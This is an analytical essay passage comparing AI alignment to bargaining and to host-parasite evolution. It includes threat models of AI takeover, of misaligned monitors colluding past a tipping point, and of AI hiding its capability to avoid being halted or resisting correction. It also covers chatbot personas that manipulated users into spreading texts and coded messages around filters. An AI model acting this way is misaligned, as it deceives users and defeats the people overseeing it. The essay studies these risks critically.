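The numbers depend on the units in which the model measures the two payoffs, so an alignment of 0.61 means little by itself. Mohseni emphasises that the required alignment approaches perfection as capability grows. This holds only if the AI's goal can never be fully satisfied and each extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to what people lose. More resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but that doesn't establish that their value keeps rising with capability. Mohseni tested thousands of combinations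 of parameter values. Among those where AI was very independent, bargaining power was strong and people had much to lose from conflict, the median required alignment was 0.984 when the value of resources to the AI grew with capability and 0.511 when it did not.

In a rich economy, people might need a smaller share of resources, which would reduce *x* in the formula. If κ rises to 1,000 but resources also become 1,000 times as productive when people use them, people need only a thousandth of them. Then κ*x* is 1, as it was when κ was 10, and the required alignment is again about 0.61. Growth can therefore make the requirement much easier to meet, but an AI with no alignment would still gain by taking that last thousandth. People may also need a minimum amount of land, food and energy to live.

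An AI aligned with a poor measure of human welfare is less aligned with people than it appears. Suppose an AI has an alignment of 0.9, but half of the measure it cares about stays the same however people are doing. In Mohseni's model, it bargains like an AI that cares about people directly and has an alignment of about 0.82. At κ = 100, people need an alignment above 0.94, so both values are too low.

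### An AI with no reason to do harm

In the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that people would also become less of an obstacle as they lost influence. Hunter-gatherers today would be easy to harm, but most people have no reason to harm them because they are in no one's way. People unintentionally kill wild animals by clearing forests, but Barnett thinks AI would treat people better than that because people can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also want rules that protect weaker agents, since stronger AI systems may one day surpass them.

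If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, Mohseni agrees that people need not be worse off than before. The mutualism would end without hurting them. Barnett's comparison is less reassuring if the AI wants people's land or energy. Hunter-gatherers have often lost land to farmers and miners who had no particular ill will toward them.

A critic in the same discussion points out that an agreement both sides prefer to conflict may amount to extortion, as when an AI offers not to release a disease if people pay it. Barnett replies that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI increases total economic output. That does not follow, because people can lose more from a shrinking share than they gain from growth. In the example above, AI made resources ten times as productive, but people's share fell to a twentieth and their payoff fell by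 38 per cent.

People may also want to keep the power to correct AI, even if AI leaves them materially comfortable. Mohseni considers the case in which no amount of consumption would make up for losing all such control, and the AI has all the bargaining power. Suppose half of people's welfare depends on control, and the AI has fully achieved its goal. If full human control would lead to a correction 10 per cent of the time, the AI must have an alignment of at least 0.17 to accept it. If it would lead to a correction 90 per cent of the time, the minimum is 0.64. The more likely oversight is to lead to a correction, the more aligned the AI must therefore be to accept it, even if its goal has a limit.

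### Keeping misaligned systems rare

So far, alignment has been a fixed quality of one AI. A population of AI systems can become less aligned if systems that leave less to people spread faster. Suppose that each system grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned systems leave people a share *x<sub>a</sub>*, and misaligned ones leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned system with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. An aligned system then keeps 1 − *x<sub>a</sub>* and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σ*q* on average, so misaligned systems spread when

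σ*q* < *x<sub>a</sub>*

Sanctions must be stronger when aligned systems give more. Similarly, a legume's sanctions must harm a rhizobium that fixes no nitrogen at least as much as the rhizobium benefits from not fixing it.

If AI systems do the monitoring, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread among the monitors. Suppose that aligned systems leave people a share of 0.2, the penalty is 0.8, and monitors catch half of misaligned systems while these are rare. The expected sanction is then 0.4, which is well above 0.2. If misaligned systems make up 30 per cent of the population, detection falls to 0.35 and the expected sanction to 0.28, so they still decline. At 60 per cent, detection is 0.2 and the expected sanction is only 0.16, so they spread until they take over. The tipping point is

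1 − 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5

or half the population. If the monitors started out catching only three in ten, it would be about 17 per cent.

Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. This is hard to do if the only systems capable of judging an advanced AI are others like it. The model also assumes that monitors never penalise an aligned system by mistake. Lo and Zhao found that such mistakes can make severe penalties counterproductive.

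The main assumption is that systems spread by keeping resources for themselves. When developers decide which systems to copy, Mohseni counts their choices as sanctions too. These sanctions work only if developers can recognise misaligned systems and want to get rid of them.

Even a population in which every AI cares somewhat about people has a free-rider problem. When one system gives resources to people, every other system that cares about people benefits too, so each would rather let another give. Systems that give less grow faster. Mohseni shows that if even one system with resources of its own is less aligned than a single AI would need to be, people's welfare eventually falls to its former level or below. One generous AI would not be enough to prevent this.

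### Influence lost without betrayal

People can lose leverage even if no AI system tries to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People can influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A government that needs people's work and taxes also has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, and companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

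If AI takes over the work, that incentive weakens. Companies may replace staff just to keep up with their competitors. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make people less useful even before AI could do the work. Companies that profit from AI can then spend more on influencing politics and public opinion, and governments that rely on taxes from those companies need their citizens less.

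Kulveit and colleagues write that people might remain rich while losing their say over what the economy is for, or might become unable to afford land, energy and food. Economic growth could hide either change.

This is mainly an argument about incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong those incentives are. Mohseni cites research suggesting that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. That fits the argument, but Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, so strong institutions may outlast the incentives that helped to create them. People can also still use their votes and property to resist. Much depends on whether they do so while votes and property are still effective, which is hard if each step brings them cheaper goods and services.

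Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would not be enough for every AI to do what its designers intend. This is compatible with Mohseni's view that enough alignment can replace leverage, because alignment in Mohseni's model means caring about people in general. An AI that faithfully helps a company replace its workers may be aligned with the company's owners and do little for anyone else.

### What to measure and who controls it

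Mohseni recommends measuring how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is. The two can differ widely, since a system that can do a week's programming may still need people to repair a data centre's cooling pumps. It would help to know how far and how soon AI output would fall if people stopped supplying labour, chips or electric power. Data centres could run for a long time without new chips but only briefly without electricity. It also matters how much people would suffer from such a stoppage, because they cannot credibly threaten one that would hurt them more than the AI.

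Counting the essential jobs that only people can do would give better warning of a loss of leverage than measuring the share of all jobs that AI has taken. If keeping AI running requires ten jobs and machines can do nine of them, AI still needs people. People's leverage may stay high until machines can do the last job, and then suddenly collapse. Smith describes an economic model, by Korinek and Suh, in which wages fall abruptly in much the same way.

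The number of people now employed can also be a poor guide. A farmer might keep an old horse working for years after raising a replacement had stopped making sense. Olmstead and Rhode analysed the switch to tractors as a decision about when to replace equipment, and concluded that the switch was much faster than the long coexistence of horses and tractors suggests. The equivalent for AI would be to compare how many people the newest chip factories and power stations need with how many older ones need for the same output.

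Such facts may be easier to check than capability, which an AI may have reason to hide. Suppose that people will halt any system they know to be highly capable, and that a system loses 10 units of payoff by hiding its ability and gains 100 by being allowed to continue. The system then does better by hiding its ability unless people would detect this at least 90 per cent of the time. In Mohseni's model, aligned systems have this incentive as well as misaligned ones, so hiding ability does not show that a system is misaligned. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone.

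A needed input gives leverage only to those who can withhold it. If several groups of electricians can do the same work, an AI can play them off against each other until each group accepts no more than it would get if bargaining failed. The groups have leverage only if they act together, whereas a company that is the sole supplier of an essential machine has leverage on its own.

Mohseni gives an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls what AI needs. Even with no alignment, this group stays better off than before until AI is about 92 per cent independent. To be better off, the rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 when AI is 50 per cent independent, and 0.96 when it is 90 per cent independent. The gap comes from assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. A government that controlled the chip supply could use it to protect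 everyone. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that its reasons for doing so may weaken once it no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes.

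## Three published arguments put to the test

Boudry questions predictions of human extinction in *What Does AI Want?*, writing that "parasites almost never kill off their host populations". He adds that viruses often become less lethal over time and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. The parasite comparison might reassure people even if they lose most of their leverage over AI, because hosts cannot bargain with their parasites either, yet their species usually survive.

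The claim is about feral AI systems, which copy themselves outside human control, and Boudry expects they could still do plenty of damage. In his longer essay, he also allows an exception for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it wins before anyone can respond, though he finds this very implausible.

### Why parasites harm their hosts at all

Biologists once expected all parasites to become harmless eventually, since a parasite that kills its host loses its home. *Death is overrated* describes how Roy Anderson and Robert May changed this view with what biologists now call trade-off theory. A parasite that multiplies faster does more damage, but it may also infect more new hosts while its host lives. Selection favours the level of harm that spreads the parasite best, which need not be low.

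Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, set out the standard formula for how many new infections one infected host causes:

*R*<sub>0</sub> = β*S* / (μ + ν + γ)

Here β is the transmission rate, *S* is the density of hosts that can still catch the parasite, and ν is the death rate caused by the infection, which biologists call virulence. The death rate from other causes is μ, and the recovery rate is γ. The top of the fraction is the number of new infections per day. Dividing by the bottom is the same as multiplying by the average number of days an infection lasts.

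Suppose μ and γ add up to 0.1 per day and an infected host causes 2√ν new infections per day, so each further increase in harm adds less transmission than the one before.

| Death rate from infection (ν, per day) | Share of infected hosts it kills | New infections per host (*R*<sub>0</sub>) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 91% | 1.8 |

The most successful strain in this example kills half the hosts it infects. *R*<sub>0</sub> peaks only because each increase in harm adds less transmission than the one before. If transmission rose in proportion to ν, *R*<sub>0</sub> would keep rising too, and selection would favour ever more harmful strains.

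Some evidence fits the theory well. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* reports tests of many strains of a bacterium that makes birds' eyes swell. Strains that caused more swelling infected other birds faster, but those that caused a moderate amount had the highest estimated fitness. But the number of bacteria in a bird had little effect on transmission, so the usual explanation, that faster multiplication causes both the harm and the spread, may be wrong in this case. Cressler and colleagues find surprisingly few direct demonstrations of the trade-off, partly because experimenters seldom measure the quantities in the formula.

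Myxoma virus, which people brought to Australia to control European rabbits, supports Boudry's remark that viruses often become less lethal. The course notes *evolution of virulence* give the figures. The virus at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and rabbit numbers fell by 90 per cent. The death rate among infected rabbits then dropped to about 90 per cent, and later fell further. As the rabbits evolved resistance, the death rate from one moderately severe strain fell from 90 per cent to about 50.

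### The fungus that killed off its hosts

The formula also explains why a parasite seldom drives a species extinct. As hosts die, the density of susceptible hosts (*S*) falls, and the parasite finds fewer new ones. The most successful strain in the table starts with an *R*<sub>0</sub> of 3.2, so it begins to die out once *S* falls below about 31 per cent of its original level (1/3.2). The remaining hosts are then fairly safe, but only if the parasite cannot live anywhere else.

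The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which attacks the skin of amphibians, can live on many host species. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers have found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species sampled. Some species carry it without much harm and keep it common, so it goes on infecting vulnerable species however rare they become. If it kills frogs faster than they can reproduce, so that a population shrinks by 30 per cent a year, 100,000 frogs will dwindle to about 80 in 20 years (0.7<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.0008).

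Amphibian species differ greatly in how a related fungus affects them. *Broad host susceptibility of North American amphibian species to Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* reports experiments in which researchers exposed 35 species to it. The fungus infected 74 per cent of the species but killed animals in only 35 per cent of them. The researchers expect most North American amphibian communities to include resistant species, carriers, and species in which the fungus multiplies.

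In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, including 90 presumed extinctions. They first worked out rules of thumb for Australia, where the University of Maryland reports that more than 40 frog species have declined in 30 years and seven have died out. They then asked researchers elsewhere to help apply the rules worldwide.

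Lambert and Womack (2020) and their team called the data and methods behind the 501 declines "deficient". Scheele's team replied in *Response to Comment on Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss* (2020) that the critics had looked at the evidence too narrowly, and stood by the figure. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* had earlier looked at 421 species that the international Red List described as threatened by the disease, and found confirmed illness from the fungus in only 15 per cent. Amphibians also suffer from habitat loss, pollution and other diseases, and little remains to test from species that vanished decades ago. The total is therefore uncertain, but neither side denies that the fungus is dangerous to amphibians. Even a much lower count would still be an exception to Boudry's rule.

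### Is AI tied to one host?

A feral AI running on stolen computers today would resemble a parasite with a single host, because if people died out, the power stations would stop and so would the AI. But machines that could run power stations and make chips would keep the AI going while people declined, as tolerant frogs do for the fungus. Cressler and colleagues likewise warn that the usual predictions about virulence may not hold for parasites that can also grow outside their hosts.

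An AI could also harm people without living off them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that people and AI systems use some of the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently would eventually divert something people need to survive. That would make it a competitor, and competitors gain when a rival disappears. Boudry concedes in a footnote that our ancestors drove several large animal species extinct. His reply, which no longer relies on how parasites behave, is that those animals were no match for an intelligent species with tools, whereas feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI.

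Smallpox is another awkward case for Boudry's claim about arms races. He mentions it as the only infectious disease people have eradicated. That contest ended in permanent victory for the side that could plan. Smallpox had no host except people, so vaccination eventually left it nowhere to survive. An AI with foresight might look for a similar weakness in us.

Boudry's rule is a good reason to doubt that feral AI would wipe people out while it still needs them. It doesn't apply to an AI that can do without people, and it doesn't rule out enormous harm short of extinction. Australia's rabbits, for example, survived as a population, but only one in ten was left.

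### Do rivals usually learn to live together?

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, argues that a powerful AI whose goals conflict with ours would probably still cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Its reason is that powerful agents with different goals usually end up treating each other in one of these ways.

Its examples come from animals and people. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. People could wipe out bees but protect them for their pollination. We mostly swim away from jellyfish, and we ignore plankton. Criminal gangs and large companies tend to look for new markets instead of trying to destroy their rivals, since a cornered rival can do a lot of damage.

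The essay then considers the objection that AI could be far more powerful than any of these. It argues that greater ability would make it easier for an AI to eliminate people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. People have no joint projects with ants, for example, because the two cannot communicate, but a very capable AI could communicate with people. Greater ability by itself is therefore no reason to expect more catastrophes.

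The examples are mostly fair, but the essay also relies on how common such outcomes are, which depends on which pairs of species are counted. Suppose that only 1,000 of a million pairs compete for the same land, and that one species eliminates the other in half of those. Catastrophe then occurs in 0.05 per cent of all pairs but in 50 per cent of those that compete. The many sea creatures that people ignore are therefore weak evidence about an AI that would compete with us for electricity. A count of living species also leaves out those that went extinct through such competition.

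The reply about power fails when the weaker side has something the stronger side wants. Suppose the stronger side would need 1,000 units of resources to eliminate a rival, or 10 a year to avoid it, and the rival occupies land worth 2 a year. Over 50 years, the stronger side would lose 50 × (10 + 2) = 600 units by coexisting, which is less than it would use to eliminate the rival. If the stronger side becomes ten times as capable, elimination and avoidance each take a tenth as much, but the land is still worth 2 a year. Elimination then takes 100 units, which is less than the 50 × (1 + 2) = 150 lost by coexisting.

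If the land were worth nothing to the stronger side, coexistence would cost half as much as elimination at both levels of ability, in line with the essay's prediction. Coexistence would also cost the more capable side less than elimination if trade with the rival brought in more than 1 unit a year. So the result depends on what people have that an AI wants, and on what they can offer it. The bees in the essay can offer pollination, which people can't easily replace.

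The essay's point that fighting is very damaging assumes that the weaker side survives the first attack and can fight back. Gangs and companies learn to avoid each other over many clashes. If an AI could seize control once and for all, the two sides would have no such chance to learn. Calling these peaceful outcomes an "equilibrium" doesn't support the essay's case either, because extinction is also stable.

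Small risks of irreversible harm also add up across many systems. If each of 100 AI systems independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The essay could therefore be right about what usually happens even if the overall risk of catastrophe were high.

The essay concedes that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species, and that AI might domesticate people. It compares domesticated people to a Bengal cat, which no longer has to hunt. A broiler chicken, which is also domesticated but lives badly, would be an equally valid comparison. The essay does show that a conflict of goals need not lead to war, though some pessimists write as if it must. However, its examples cannot show how likely war is.

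### Does the way a symbiont spreads predict its harm?

Many symbionts pass from parent to offspring (vertical transmission), while others infect unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission). A symbiont that can only pass to its host's offspring dies out if the host doesn't reproduce, so selection should make it less harmful to the host.

Suppose that a host with a mild strain has two offspring, both of which inherit the strain, and would infect 0.2 other hosts if every host it met were uninfected. A host with a harsh strain has only 1.2 offspring but would infect 1.5 others. If a fraction *h* of the hosts they meet are uninfected, the mild strain produces 2 + 0.2*h* new infections and the harsh one 1.2 + 1.5*h*. The harsh strain does better only when *h* is above about 0.62, so it wins early in an epidemic but loses its advantage as infection spreads and fewer uninfected hosts remain. Cressler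 and colleagues describe the same feedback in more detailed models.

Bull, Molineux and Rice (1991) tested the idea in *Selection of Benevolence in a Host–Parasite System*, using a virus that lives in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* without killing it. When they prevented the virus from infecting new cells, it could multiply only as its hosts divided, and selection favoured variants that harmed the hosts less. When the virus could spread by infection, more harmful variants gained the advantage.

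Sachs and Wilcox (2006) did something similar with a partner that normally helps its host. *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum* describes algae that live inside jellyfish and feed them sugars. Some of the algae could pass only from a young jellyfish to its buds, while others had to leave one host and infect another. The algae that spread by infection evolved to multiply and disperse faster, and their hosts grew and reproduced less.

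Cressler and colleagues judge that experiments and comparisons between species strongly support the prediction that vertical transmission selects for less harmful parasites. Among the worms that infect fig wasps, for example, species that spread more between unrelated wasps do more harm. But *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* found that vertical transmission made the plants more resistant as well as the virus milder, so part of the drop in disease was due to evolution in the host.

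Results for other routes of transmission are less clear. Biologists expected parasites carried between hosts by insects to be more harmful, because a sick host need not move about to spread them. Mathematical models showed that this is not generally true. Biologists also expected more harm from parasites that survive long outside a host. Smallpox and tuberculosis fit this pattern, since they last much longer outside the body than cold viruses, but a comparison of 16 viruses that infect *Escherichia coli* found the opposite. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* reviewed 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and found no common link between harm and transmission.

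The jellyfish algae themselves show why the rule shouldn't be applied too simply. In the wild they mostly spread through seawater, which should make them parasites, yet they help their hosts. Rhizobia also reach each new plant from the soil, but the plant's sanctions keep most of them useful. How a symbiont spreads can indicate the direction of selection, but another force may outweigh that effect.

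### Chatbot personas that spread themselves

*Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 essay, applies the rule to "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopted in long conversations, often with mystical talk of spirals and recursion. Some personas persuaded users to post texts online that would bring out a similar character in another user's chatbot, or to leave messages for other AI systems to read. The essay builds on reports by Adele Lopez, who found the behaviour concentrated in OpenAI's GPT-4o after it gained a memory of past conversations.

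According to the essay, the parasite is the pattern of text and ideas that gets copied, not the chatbot or the character. A persona can therefore be kind, and even sincere, while the pattern behind it spreads in a way that harms users. This addresses Boudry's objection that a language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because the pattern can become more common whether or not the model has any interests.

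The conditions for selection seem to hold. People alter the texts they pass on, the copies resemble the originals, and some texts attract more users than others. None of this requires foresight. The essay predicts that personas will evolve differently depending on how they spread. Those that depend on a long relationship with one person should become milder, while those that spread quickly between strangers, or directly between AI systems, can do more damage and still spread.

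The experiments on viruses and algae support this less than they seem to, because users do not pass a persona to their children at birth. Trade-off theory is a better guide. A persona that keeps a user for two years and spreads to one new user every six months reaches four people. One that exhausts its user in two months but spreads to three new users a month reaches six. The harsher persona spreads further here, but it would fall behind if its users quit after five weeks.

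The essay stated that if personas still had much the same style and the same kind of user in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. It also predicted that personas would get around any filters within months, and noted that some already wrote to one another in code. Lineages may blur, though, because people can mix any two texts. A chatbot might also work out deliberately how to make a message spread. Change would then be faster than selection alone could produce, and biology would be a poorer guide to it.

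One commenter on the essay who had followed a set of cases found that only about half were still active. Another argued that new cases largely stopped after GPT-4o was withdrawn. If so, much of the behaviour probably came from how OpenAI had trained that model, since a pattern able to move freely between models should have survived better. A fair test would compare personas that spread by different routes on the same model and measure what happened to their users. Until then, the essay offers a sensible hypothesis, and the transmission rule fits that hypothesis better than it fits most claims about AI.

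### People and AI as one reproducing unit

If vertical transmission makes symbionts milder, an AI passed from parents to children might become a safer partner. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, a 2023 paper by the biologist Paul Rainey, describes a society in which every child receives an AI derived from the ones the parents used. The AI would keep what it had learned with the parents, and families would differ in the partnerships they passed on. Selection could then act on person and AI together, as it acts on a cell and its mitochondria, though Rainey does not promise that this would be safe.

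Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, compares this with two other routes. In the first, AI might remain a lasting part of society that affects which people have children but does not reproduce alongside them. No new unit would form, because nothing would pass on the combination of people and AI. In the second, AI systems might form lineages of their own and later become partners of people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their host. Rainey expects such partners to need sanctions or partner choice to stay aligned.

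Unlike the ancestors of mitochondria, AI was made by people, so Rainey looks for cases in which a lineage produced its own future partner or enemy. The clearest cases are cancers that spread from one animal to another, such as those of dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. These cancers began as an animal's own cells but still became parasites, with a long evolutionary history of their own.

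Today's AI systems meet few of the conditions for inheritance within families. Suppose a child's AI took half of its distinctive traits from the parents' AI and half from a company's update for all users. After three generations, only an eighth of the original difference between families would remain, leaving little variation for selection to act on. Updates that reach every customer at once are closer to horizontal transmission. Companies also replace their models many times in one human generation, so competition between models could change them long before competition between families had much effect.

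Rainey thinks businesses might reach this point sooner. A firm's routines, knowledge and training methods could all be stored in an AI system, which the owners could then copy into a new firm with new staff. The new firm would resemble the old one. Competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and would probably keep the workers who complied best with the AI's decisions.

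That example shows that vertical transmission offers little reassurance, because selection for the success of a combined unit need not favour the freedom or happiness of its parts. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that such a unit would not automatically have a single mind, so the AI would not necessarily share the person's wishes.

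Rainey calls the analysis speculative. Based on it, people could watch for rules or business practices that tie the copying of an AI to the copying of a family or firm. But the analysis does not support the hope that an AI will be good for a family just because it stays with them for generations.

### Findings without their conditions

*Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* shows why trade-off theory cannot predict whether the virus that causes COVID-19 will become milder or more severe. According to trade-off theory, a pathogen's harm is limited when death shortens the time in which a host can infect others. Deaths from COVID-19 do not shorten that time, and the virus can also survive in other animals. The theory therefore does not support what many people hoped during the pandemic, that the virus would become mild because "viruses always do".

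Pessimists can also leave out conditions their arguments depend on. The chytrid fungus shows that a parasite can destroy a host species, but someone who cites it against Boudry still has to explain what would keep an AI running as the human population declined.

Other mistakes come from applying a rule about populations to a single planner. Trade-off theory describes which strains become common when many compete. If someone argues that one very capable AI would spare people because parasites that kill their hosts leave fewer descendants, the argument fails even if the AI needs people. Such an AI has no competing strains, and it would spare people only if it foresaw the loss and cared about it.

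Rana and Singh offer a practical way to tell the two situations apart: regulators should ask whether the whole system around a model can evolve, with copying, inheritance, variation and selection all present, as well as how capable or deceptive the model is. Texts that users copy and alter may well pass that test, but a single model that runs for years without changing does not. Predictions about such a model's behaviour have to start from its goals.
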